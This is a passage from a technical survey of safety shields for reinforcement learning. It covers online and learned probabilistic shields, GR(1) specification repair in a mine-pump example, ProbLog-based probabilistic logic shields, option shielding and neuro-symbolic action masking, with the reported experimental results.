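Computing the risk of every action in every state before training takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute only the risks the agent is about to need. Their method suits agents that make decisions only occasionally, such as a robot that chooses a direction only where corridors meet. While the robot is still travelling, the program calculates the probabilities of where the other agents will be when it arrives. It then calculates the risk of each of the robot's options over a fixed number of further turns, called the horizon, and applies the relative rule to those risks. If another agent chooses a corridor in the meantime, the program can update the result.

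Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the learner must avoid collisions and collect five apples before its opponent does. In 200 computations per setting, computing the shield never took more than a second for horizons of up to 17 turns. At 20 turns it averaged less than a second but took about 3 seconds in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially from there. Computing an offline shield with a horizon of 10 for a similar game had taken about 6 hours. With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision. After training it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for the unshielded agent.

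The horizon is more than a way to save time. Over an unlimited future the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, which makes the comparison between actions useless, and errors in the model accumulate. But a shield with a horizon has no information about dangers beyond it. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. In one of their tasks, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in:

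| Horizon in steps | Average reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The shield used a 5% risk limit throughout. That limit is much stricter over 200 steps than over 6 because there is more time for something to go wrong, so reward and violations both fall. In another task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 or less, it chose the road with the higher reward and reached an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 or more, it took the safe road, had no violations, and received a reward of 5.12 instead of 9.57.

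### Estimating the probabilities before training

All these shields depend on accurate probabilities. If an action leads to a crash in 6% of cases but caused one in only 2 of 50 trials (4%), a shield with a limit of 5% will permit it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each probability with an interval that very likely contains the true value, and compute the shield using the worst values in the intervals.

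The intervals shrink slowly. If N trials of an action never produce a slip, the upper end of the interval for slipping is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

where τ is the chance of error the designer accepts for this one interval. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, τ is 0.05/1,000. After 10 trials without a slip, the shield must still allow for a slip probability of 0.65. After 1,000 trials the figure is 0.011, and after 20,000 it is 0.0005. Even then, the trials cannot prove that slipping is impossible. The program therefore needs a list of the possible transitions, or at least a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

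In return, the guarantee holds from the first step of training and continues afterwards. With the chosen confidence, the total probability of a violation stays below the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the trials themselves, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues run in a simulator where they can try every action in every state and a crash does no harm. Data from earlier operation would also work if it included enough examples of the dangerous actions.

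The experiments use two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shield met the required safety level wherever the program could construct it. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. A shield computed from plain estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shield was safer than necessary and earned lower rewards when samples were few, but came close to a shield computed from the true probabilities when there were many. Each safety measurement uses 15 episodes for each of three training runs, which is too few to check a small violation probability precisely, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

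### Rebuilding the shield during training

Without a simulator, the agent can only learn the transition probabilities by acting. Brorholt and colleagues let it act under a provisional shield. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A Q-learner explores, the program counts the outcomes, and after every 1,000 episodes it computes new intervals for the probabilities and a new shield. The shield permits actions with at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose chance is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

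When an action's risk is estimated as an interval, the shield's caution depends on which end it uses. Suppose the limit on risk is 20% and the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. A robust shield can block an action permanently, because the agent gathers no data on blocked actions and the interval never shrinks. The shield cannot distinguish an action with a known high risk from one the agent has hardly tried.

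Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting exploration bypass the shield. In 5% of steps, the agent picks a random action from the full list, whether or not the shield permits it. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better ones. Because of the bypass, safety is not guaranteed during training. The robust shield also has no data at the start, so it rates almost every action as unsafe and mostly falls back on whichever seems least bad.

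Across 100 repetitions per setting, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities in most of the tasks, but agents using it earned less reward. Near the gravity well, an agent trained without a shield earned a reward of 30.35 but violated the rule in 99.2% of episodes. With the shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and violated the rule in 4.5% of episodes. With the learned shield, it had a similar violation rate, about 4%, but earned only 8.27.

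Caution did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft avoids another plane, the robust shield kept the agent on a mediocre route because it had good data on that route and poor data on better ones. The first shield update usually reduced the reward for a while, because it affected the learner like a sudden change in the environment. The best update interval depended on the task. Updating every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.27 to −10.46 in a task where an ant has to get around a predator, but raised it from 57.05 to 84.78 in a field of sinkholes.

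### Rules that change while the agent runs

Even when the model is accurate, the rules may be incomplete at the start. A robot in an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a rule. Computing a new shield after every discovery may take too long. Computing one in advance for every possible arrangement is infeasible, because 400 grid cells that may each contain an obstacle allow 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

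Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one shield per cell in advance, each for the single rule "never enter this cell". When the robot sees its surroundings, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and permits only actions that all of them permit. This can leave a robot between two obstacles with no permitted move, if one obstacle makes left the only safe move and the other makes right the only safe move. The program removes such positions by working backwards, as it does when solving a safety game. The result is the same shield that a computation from scratch would produce from the same model, but the program has far fewer actions to check.

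The robot sees only a small square around itself, so the shield treats everything outside the square as an obstacle. After each step, the program tries to build a shield for the new view. If the new view offers no safe action from the current position, the robot keeps using the old shield, which is still valid because the obstacles don't move. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action under this scheme. The proof does not cover people or vehicles that move into view.

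The tests used a simulated vehicle with 70 random navigation problems for each of three grids. Preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 for the finest. At run time the method took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than starting from scratch. The vehicle model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot moving at that rate couldn't wait for the slower computations. The simulated vehicle never collided, as the proof requires, but it sometimes got stuck.

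### Safe but stuck

A shield built only from safety rules allows a robot to avoid collisions by never moving, and may even force it to stay still if every action that leads towards the goal carries some danger. It can also permit a harmless-looking step through a one-way door, after which the robot can't reach the goal. Such a shield lacks a liveness requirement, which is a rule that something good, such as reaching the goal, must eventually happen.

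*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) includes such requirements in the shield. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of linear temporal logic. A specification has the form "assumptions IMPLIES guarantees", where the assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe the agent. Both sides may contain rules for single steps and goals of the form GF p, which means that p must be true again and again, forever. The restriction reduces the time needed to compute the shield from doubly exponential to polynomial.

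The winning region now consists of the states from which the agent can obey every safety rule and still reach all its goals, provided the assumptions hold. The shield blocks any action that leaves this region, including going through the one-way door. The agent can still fail to reach its goals, because the shield doesn't prevent it from staying inside the region forever without reaching them.

The main example is a pump in a mine. Two guarantees govern it:

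G (highwater IMPLIES X pump)

G (methane IMPLIES X NOT pump)

The pump must run after high water, and must stay off after methane because running it could cause an explosion. To make both rules possible to follow, the designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The designer also assumes that two steps of pumping always end the high water.

Suppose the designer adds the goal that high water must always clear eventually. The program now reports that no shield exists, because methane could stay forever and the pump could then never run. This failure reveals a hidden condition, which the designer has to add as another assumption. The assumption is that there will always be a later pair of consecutive steps without methane. It requires two steps because clearing the water takes two. No monitor can confirm a violation of this assumption, because a methane-free pair could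 still come later. The program can only warn that none has occurred for a long time.

### Repairing a specification

When methane and high water do occur together, one rule demands that the pump run and the other forbids it. No action is permitted, and the original shield has no defined behaviour. Georgescu and colleagues have a monitor watch for such failed assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

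1. A rule-learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened. Here it can simply drop the assumption that the two never coincide.
2. A second program checks whether the agent can still meet its guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. If not, it produces a counter-strategy, an example of how the environment can force a violation. The rule learner uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the check starts again.

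In the mine, the first guarantee becomes G ((highwater AND NOT methane) IMPLIES X pump). Weakening the methane rule would also remove the conflict, so logic alone does not determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping rule because they judge an explosion to be worse.

They trained deep Q-networks for 200,000 steps in a mine where the original assumption held, and then tested them in one where it could fail. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity, which varies, and a penalty for high water:

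| Controller | Reward in the test | Episodes that obey the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program computed from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with the original shield, which lets any action pass in a conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with a shield that repairs itself | −765 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimization | −780 | 1% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | −691 | 1% |

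The last two methods use cost limits instead of shields. Both had learned to obey the rules in training, but this did not carry over to a new situation. The fixed program obeyed the rules, but its electricity cost more because it cannot learn to pump when prices are low.

In a second test, on Seaquest, the designer's original shield wrongly assumes that the submarine always uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, the rate doubles once 48 of the 64 units are left. At the greatest depth, 92, a submarine that rises 4 per step needs 23 steps to surface, so the original shield lets it stay there until it has about 24 units. At the double rate, that oxygen lasts 12 steps, enough to get the submarine only about halfway up. Agents with the original shield ran out of oxygen in almost every episode. The repaired shield prevented this every time, with an average score of 59. A shield with the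 correct oxygen rule from the start scored 76, a difference within the noise of five training runs. The two methods with cost limits never ran out of oxygen either, but they scored only 20 and 22.

The repair also writes a human-readable log, so an operator can see what the agent has stopped trying to do. For Seaquest, the log records the failed assumption, the oxygen level and depth when it failed, and two rescue goals that the program removed because the submarine could no longer meet them safely.

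The method's proof guarantees that the new specification fits the observed events, that the agent can satisfy it, and that each repair leaves the rules unchanged or weakens them. One faulty sensor reading could therefore loosen a rule permanently unless someone reads the log and restores it. Repair also starts only after an assumption has failed, which is too late if the first failure is fatal. Georgescu and colleagues also note that the method needs facts that are plainly true or false, and that the loop can become slow when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

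### The cost of a model

All of these methods still need a model. Corsi and colleagues start from the vehicle's equations of motion, Brorholt and colleagues from a complete list of possible transitions, and Georgescu and colleagues from assumptions an expert wrote down. Pranger and Könighofer think few practitioners use shields because connecting one to ordinary learning software takes a lot of programming and writing the model takes skill in a specialised language.

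Tempestpy, a Python library for Tempest, largely removes the first obstacle. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk limit, then wraps the result around the learning environment as a preemptive or post-posed shield. Tempestpy can also compute reliable risk values for games that mix chance with hostile opponents, which Tempest could not do before.

Minigrid Safe, the set of grid worlds with automatically generated models, is meant to address the second obstacle. These worlds can include slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other agents that patrol or pursue. In one world, the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, with a 10% chance of sliding north or south. Averaged over five runs, agents with a risk limit of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling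 into the lava throughout training. Heck and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the limits apply to single actions and a 1% limit does not keep the risk of a whole episode below 1%.

Outside these grid worlds, the user has to write both the model and a function that translates each observation into one of the model's states. If that function is wrong, the shield looks up the permissions for a situation the agent isn't in. Pranger and Könighofer plan automatic translations for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator, and PettingZoo, a collection of environments with several agents.

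## Shields for uncertain facts: probabilistic logic

A shield depends on information about the agent's situation, which often comes from a camera or another noisy sensor. A neural network that detects obstacles outputs a probability, such as 0.8, that something is in the way. When the shield's rules accept only true or false facts, a program first rounds this probability to true if it is above 0.5 and to false otherwise.

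Rounding discards information that matters for safety. In a grid world that Yang and colleagues use, the four cells around the agent contain fire with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. After rounding, only the first cell counts as containing fire, so the shield lets the agent step into the cell with a 40% chance of fire as freely as into those with a 10% chance. The error can be larger when several uncertain facts contribute to the same danger. If three ghosts can each independently reach a cell with probability 0.4, the cell counts as safe after rounding, although the probability that at least one ghost arrives is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78.

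### Facts with probabilities

ProbLog extends Prolog, the language of the lane-changing rules, so that facts can carry probabilities. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, describe a program as a set of probabilistic facts plus a set of ordinary rules, also called clauses. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, give a small example about wet grass:

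```
0.25 :: cloudy.
0.8 :: humid.
0.5 :: sprinkler.
rain :- cloudy, humid.
wet :- rain.
wet :- sprinkler.
```

The first line makes "cloudy" true with probability 0.25. The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means AND, so it rains if it is cloudy and humid. Two rules with the same left side work like an OR.

Each way of making the facts true or false gives a possible world. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices, because ProbLog treats the facts as independent. The rules then settle everything else in that world:

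| Cloudy | Humid | Sprinkler | Wet | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 0.075 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.025 |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.1 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.075 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.025 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.1 |

The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. For "wet" that is 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.025 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. Adding the probability of rain (0.2) to that of the sprinkler (0.5) would give 0.7, which is too high because it counts the worlds with both twice.

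A logical neural network also applies its rules to numbers between 0 and 1, but they aren't probabilities like ProbLog's. With all weights at 1, its AND gives "cloudy and humid" a value of 0.25 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.05, while ProbLog gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Independence can be a poor assumption for sensors. Suppose a single ghost is certainly in one of two cells, with probability 0.5 each, and can strike from either. The probability of danger is 1, but treating the two positions as independent facts gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A designer can avoid this error with an annotated disjunction, a ProbLog statement that lists several alternatives of which exactly one is true.

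### Conditioning the policy on safety

Yang and colleagues put the policy, the sensed facts and the safety rules into one ProbLog program, which they call a probabilistic logic shield. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an article by Wen-Chi Yang, works through the case of a car at a red light with another vehicle to its right:

```
0.1 :: nothing; 0.5 :: accelerate; 0.1 :: brake; 0.1 :: left; 0.2 :: right.
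0.8 :: obstacle_front.
0.2 :: obstacle_left.
0.5 :: obstacle_right.
0.9 :: crash :- obstacle_front, accelerate.
0.4 :: crash :- obstacle_left, left.
0.4 :: crash :- obstacle_right, right.
safe :- not crash.
```

The first line is the policy, written as an annotated disjunction because the car takes exactly one action. The next three lines come from the sensors. The rules also have probabilities, since accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash only nine times in ten. If the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28.

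The shield now asks ProbLog how likely each action is, given that the outcome is safe. By the definition of conditional probability, this is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy, that is, the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all actions.

| Action | Original policy | Safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
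| do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.169 |
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.236 |
| brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.169 |
| turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.155 |
| turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.270 |

The products add up to 0.592, the safety of the original policy. Dividing each product by this sum makes actions that are safer than average more likely and all others less likely. The probability of a crash falls from 0.408 to 0.237.

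Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original one, as the program defines safety. The shielded policy's safety is the average of P(safe | s, a)² under the original policy, divided by the average of P(safe | s, a), which is the original policy's safety. This ratio is at least as large as the original policy's safety because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. ProbLog treats anything its rules can't derive as false, so the shield ignores hazards that the designer left out.

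If every action is either completely safe or completely unsafe, the formula reduces to an ordinary mask. Otherwise it blocks nothing. The car still accelerates in 24% of cases, and these account for 0.17 of the remaining crash risk of 0.237. A shield that rounded 0.8 to "true" would forbid accelerating and leave a crash risk below 0.1, so rounding is safer in this state. Rounding is worse when the danger falls just under the cutoff, as with the 40% chance of fire.

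### Why the update has two terms

With a softmax policy, multiplying an action's probability by P(safe | s, a) is the same as adding log P(safe | s, a) to its score. For accelerating, that is log 0.28 = −1.27. If accelerating earns enough reward, the network can learn to raise that action's score by 1.27 and cancel the shield. Only actions with P(safe | s, a) = 0 stay blocked, because their scores drop to minus infinity.

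Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is 0 for a completely safe policy and 0.27 for the shielded car. Their method, Probabilistic Logic Policy Gradient (PLPG), changes the parameters in the direction

Σₜ [ Ψₜ ∇ log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe | sₜ) ]

averaged over runs of the shielded policy. Ψₜ is an estimate of the return and α sets the weight of safety. (The paper prints a minus sign before the second term. That is the gradient of the loss, which the learner has to reduce.)

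The reward term uses π⁺ throughout, which removes the mismatch between the policy that acts and the policy that learns. On its own, though, it would reinforce a dangerous action that happened to earn a high reward. The safety term counteracts this. In the example, it lowers the score for accelerating by 0.15 times α times the step size and raises the scores of the other four actions. This happens even if the car doesn't accelerate, because ProbLog computes the safety of every available action at each step. But the safety term alone would only be a penalty, which takes effect gradually.

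### From rules to a circuit

Both terms need derivatives, and a set of rules doesn't obviously have any. Listing all worlds would also be slow, since n facts make 2ⁿ of them. A compiler solves both problems by rewriting the rules so that the alternatives in each OR exclude one another and the parts of each AND share no facts. "Wet" becomes "sprinkler, or no sprinkler and cloudy and humid". The program can then replace every OR with a plus sign and every AND with a multiplication sign:

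0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6

The result is an arithmetic circuit. For the car it comes to

P(safe) = n + b + a(1 − 0.9f) + l(1 − 0.4g) + r(1 − 0.4h)

where n, b, a, l and r are the probabilities of doing nothing, braking, accelerating, turning left and turning right, and f, g and h are those of an obstacle in front, on the left and on the right.

Sums and products are easy to differentiate. Derkinderen and colleagues do it in the same pass, by attaching to every number p its derivative ∇p. When two numbers are added, so are their derivatives, and multiplication follows the product rule:

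(p₁, ∇p₁) × (p₂, ∇p₂) = (p₁p₂, p₂∇p₁ + p₁∇p₂)

The derivative of P(safe) with respect to a is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the gradient then passes into the policy network. Compiling can take a long time, but it happens only once. At every later step, the program fills in new probabilities, in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

The circuit also has a derivative with respect to f, −0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45, so an update that raised safety could train the obstacle detector to report fewer obstacles. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the detectors beforehand and freezing them. The method handles only discrete actions, although they expect that extensions of ProbLog could cover continuous ones.

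### Stars, ghosts and a race track

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three simulated environments, each with an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid with stationary fires, and in the harder version one move in ten does not go as intended. In Pacman, one or two fire ghosts roam the grid. In Car Racing, a car must follow a track without driving onto the grass, and the harder track has sharper bends. The policy network sees a small greyscale image. The shield gets either the true facts ("perfect sensors") or the output of detectors that are more than 99% accurate ("noisy sensors").

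The main baselines were PPO without any shield and VSRL, a rejecting shield that rounds the readings and lets the agent draw actions until one passes. A variant of VSRL also accepted any action with a small probability ε. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, in five runs. The table gives the violations during training, scaled so that each task runs from 0 to 1:

| Task | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
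|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, harder | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that PLPG had 50.2% fewer violations than PPO and 25.7% fewer than VSRL, the rejecting shield, with perfect sensors. With noisy sensors, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. These percentages appear to be absolute differences on the 0-to-1 violation scale. Averaging the table's values for perfect sensors gives 0.78 for PPO, 0.58 for VSRL and 0.34 for PLPG, so in relative terms PLPG had 57% fewer violations than PPO and 41% fewer than VSRL. PLPG's returns were about the same as PPO's and slightly higher than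 VSRL's.

However, these results provide little evidence about the effect of rounding. The rejecting shield did no worse with noisy sensors, whose outputs it had to round, than with perfect ones. The detectors were so accurate that they probably seldom output a value near 0.5. PLPG's lead over the rejecting shield was also modest outside Car Racing.

In Car Racing, the rejecting shield with perfect sensors raised the violation rate by 0.18 points, a relative increase of 31%, compared with no shield. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed or how it slides. By the time grass shows up beside a fast car, blocking "accelerate" and one direction of steering may not keep it on the track. Yang and colleagues argue that where sensors are this limited, an agent must be able to take slightly unsafe actions to learn, which VSRL forbids. The rules also apply only when there is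 grass on exactly one side of the car, so they allow any action when there is grass on both.

That explanation can't account for PLPG's success with perfect sensors, because every action is then either safe or unsafe and PLPG blocks exactly the same actions as VSRL. The update is a more likely cause. Even with the safety term switched off, PLPG had only 0.58 and 0.32 violations on the two tracks, compared with 0.84 and 0.67 for VSRL.

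Turning on the safety term lowered these figures further, to 0.21 and 0.17. This is odd, because if the shield has removed every unsafe action, P_π⁺(safe | s) is 1 and the safety loss has no gradient. The paper notes that PLPG reduces to the reward term in this case. Either the drop is chance variation across only five runs, or the software computed the loss from the unshielded policy. The safety term should matter when sensors are noisy, and there it reduced violations by 15.5% on average.

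Increasing α, the weight on safety, did not always reduce violations. The best values were between 0.1 and 1. At α = 5 in the easier version of Stars, the noisy-sensor agent's return fell from 0.74 to 0.17 and its violations rose from 0.01 to 0.50. Yang and colleagues picked the α with the fewest violations in each task. Plain VSRL has nothing to tune, so it did not have this advantage.

### The cost of looking ahead

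Because the rules are separate from the policy network, a user can replace them without retraining. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents software for trying this in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games. The user writes a ProbLog file and a function that supplies the sensor values. Under a typical rule, a move is unsafe if there is lava in that direction. This rule isn't enough in one of the paper's dungeons, which has a slippery floor, because an agent that walks alongside the lava may slide into it.

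A ProbLog program can look further ahead if it includes rules for how things move. In Pacman, the two-step version assumes that the agent makes one move and then stands still, and that a ghost may go to any neighbouring cell. This doesn't require transition probabilities, but it does require sensors for every cell from which a ghost could arrive. Yang and colleagues measured the cost:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compiling (s) | Evaluating (s) | Return | Violations |
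|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

The second step brings the largest gain. The number of sensors grows only with the square of the distance, but the circuit has to cover their combinations. At four steps, an evaluation takes 27 seconds, which is too slow for an agent that trains for hundreds of thousands of steps. The paper gives no results for four steps.

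### Learning the safety of whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the one-step program and has the agent learn the rest from experience. The agent chooses among options, behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". Each option o has a policy πₒ for the single steps and a probability βₒ(s) of ending when it reaches state s. The shield needs the probability that the whole option runs without a violation. If the steps are safe with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.8, that probability is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

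Since an option can unfold in many ways, its safety is an average of such products. Ascari and colleagues write it as a recursion:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( βₒ(s′) + (1 − βₒ(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

The average runs over the option's next action a and the next state s′. The ProbLog program supplies the first factor, which is the safety of the next step. The second factor is the safety of the rest of the option, or 1 if the option ends in s′, since nothing more can go wrong.

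Computing this average would require the transition probabilities, so the agent instead learns an estimate, the safety critic, much as Q-learning learns values. After each step, it moves the estimate for s towards the expression inside the average, using the s′ it just observed. If all estimates for the three-step option start at 0.5 and the step size is 1, the estimates for the three positions are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.8 after the first run. After the second they are 0.45, 0.72 and 0.8, and after the third they reach the correct values of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.8.

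Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if no option lasts longer than N steps, and that applying it N times to any starting values reaches that solution. The proof concerns exact averages, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural critic will be accurate. Because the solution doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among options, a designer can train the critic beforehand on data from any policy for choosing them, or while the agent learns its task. The shield then reweights options the way Yang and colleagues reweight actions.

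The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. During school time, pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal. The larger map also has a military zone that is always forbidden, and the safe route is a long detour. On the smaller map, the agent has to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3, whatever it chooses, so braking next to a pedestrian may come too late. Four options take the agent to the next intersection in each direction. All agents used PPO, with ten runs of 500,000 steps each. The table shows how far option shielding reduced violations:

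| Map | Compared with | Critic trained while learning | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | options without a shield | 87% | near-zero violations |
| large | options with a Lagrangian cost limit | 83% | near-zero violations |
| small | options with a Lagrangian cost limit | 80% | 99% |
| small | options with penalties | 79% | 99% |
| small | one-step logic shield on single actions | 75% | 98% |

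On the large map, agents limited to single actions never learned to reach the goal, with or without the one-step shield. Agents with options, which are longer behaviours, reached it even without a shield, so the success comes from the options and the lower number of violations comes from the shield. On the small map, nearly all agents learned good policies.

The middle column is the fairer measure. A critic can only learn that an option is dangerous from data in which an agent takes that option, and training the critic beforehand moves those trials to a separate phase.

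Computing time stayed low because the program is evaluated only one step deep. On the large map, 100,000 steps took 100 seconds with plain PPO, 156 seconds with a neural critic that learned during training, and 182 seconds with the one-step shield on single actions.

The experiments assume that suitable options are given, the rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise, so they test the longer horizon but not the handling of uncertain readings. The formula also treats the safety of each step as independent once the path is known, so an error that persists over several steps, such as a fogged camera, would distort the product. The critic covers only what happens before the option ends, so an option that leads safely to an intersection with no safe way out still gets a safety of 1. This is the same problem as the car and the cliff, but with options instead of single actions.

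### Several agents

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own ProbLog shield, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. They use "safe" for any behaviour the designer wants, including cooperation. In Stag-Hunt, two players earn 5 each if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts hare earns 2 regardless, and a player who hunts the stag alone receives a penalty. Agents without a shield settled on hare. Agents whose shield forbade hare earned 5 every time, because both could only hunt the stag.

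A grid version of the game is more informative because the agents must also find the stag and arrive together. Two agents without a shield earned a reward of 14 per episode. A weak shield, which called for cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, raised this to 68, and a stronger shield raised it to 387. In groups of five, shielding some of the agents also made the others more cooperative, most of all when they shared one neural network.

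The single-agent guarantee applies to each agent. The shielded policies are at least as safe as the originals on average, but any single step can still break a rule. Chatterji and Acar also extend the method to Q-learning by adding the safety loss to the usual squared error. As printed, their target takes the maximum over all next actions, so blocked actions can inflate it.

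## Learning the facts and the masks from experience

Most of the shields described so far get the truth values of their propositions from a hand-written parser, a simulator or pretrained detectors. An agent can also learn these values while it learns its task. If the designer has written down the rules, the agent only has to learn which propositions are true in each state; otherwise, it has to learn directly which actions it may take. In both cases it learns from feedback on its own actions, including some that break the rules.

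### Sudoku from pictures

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to fill in a Sudoku board one cell at a time. No number may appear twice in a row or column. In the visual version, the agent sees only a picture with handwritten digits. The rules use propositions such as "cell (1,2) contains a 1", and the agent has to learn from the picture which are true.

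The designer supplies a precondition for each action and a domain constraint. A precondition is a formula that must be true before the agent may take the action. On a 2 × 2 board, for example, writing a 1 in cell (1,1) requires that neither (1,2) nor (2,1) contains a 1. The domain constraint describes which boards are possible. For example, a cell cannot contain both a 1 and a 2. The constraint must also include the ban on repeated numbers, because the training labels depend on it. A 2 × 2 board has eight propositions (four cells times two numbers), which give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of truth values. Only 35 of these are legal boards, counting the empty and partly filled ones.

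### A circuit that excludes impossible boards

Han and colleagues' method, NSAM, compiles the domain constraint into a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD). This is a circuit of AND and OR gates that gives every impossible combination a probability of exactly zero. For a single cell with the propositions "one" and "two", which cannot both be true, the circuit is

(one AND NOT two) OR (NOT one AND (two OR NOT two))

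Each input of an OR gate has a weight, and the weights at a gate add up to 1. Suppose the first half of the formula has a weight of 0.7 and the second half 0.3. Inside the second half, "two" and "NOT two" have weights of 0.5 each. The cell then contains a 1 with probability 0.7, a 2 with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and is empty with probability 0.15. Two independent detectors that gave "one" 0.7 and "two" 0.5 would assign a probability of 0.35 to a cell with both numbers. ProbLog's annotated disjunctions also prevent this error within one cell, but a PSDD can enforce any constraint in propositional logic, including those that link different cells.

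A program can evaluate a PSDD in a single pass of multiplications and additions, as it can the circuits for ProbLog rules. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) shows that the same kind of pass can also count the combinations that satisfy a formula. For the cell, with every input set to 1, the count is 1 × 1 + 1 × (1 + 1) = 3. To find the most likely combination, the program takes the maximum at each OR gate instead of the sum. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints. The largest visual board, 5 × 5, has 125 propositions and 782 clauses.

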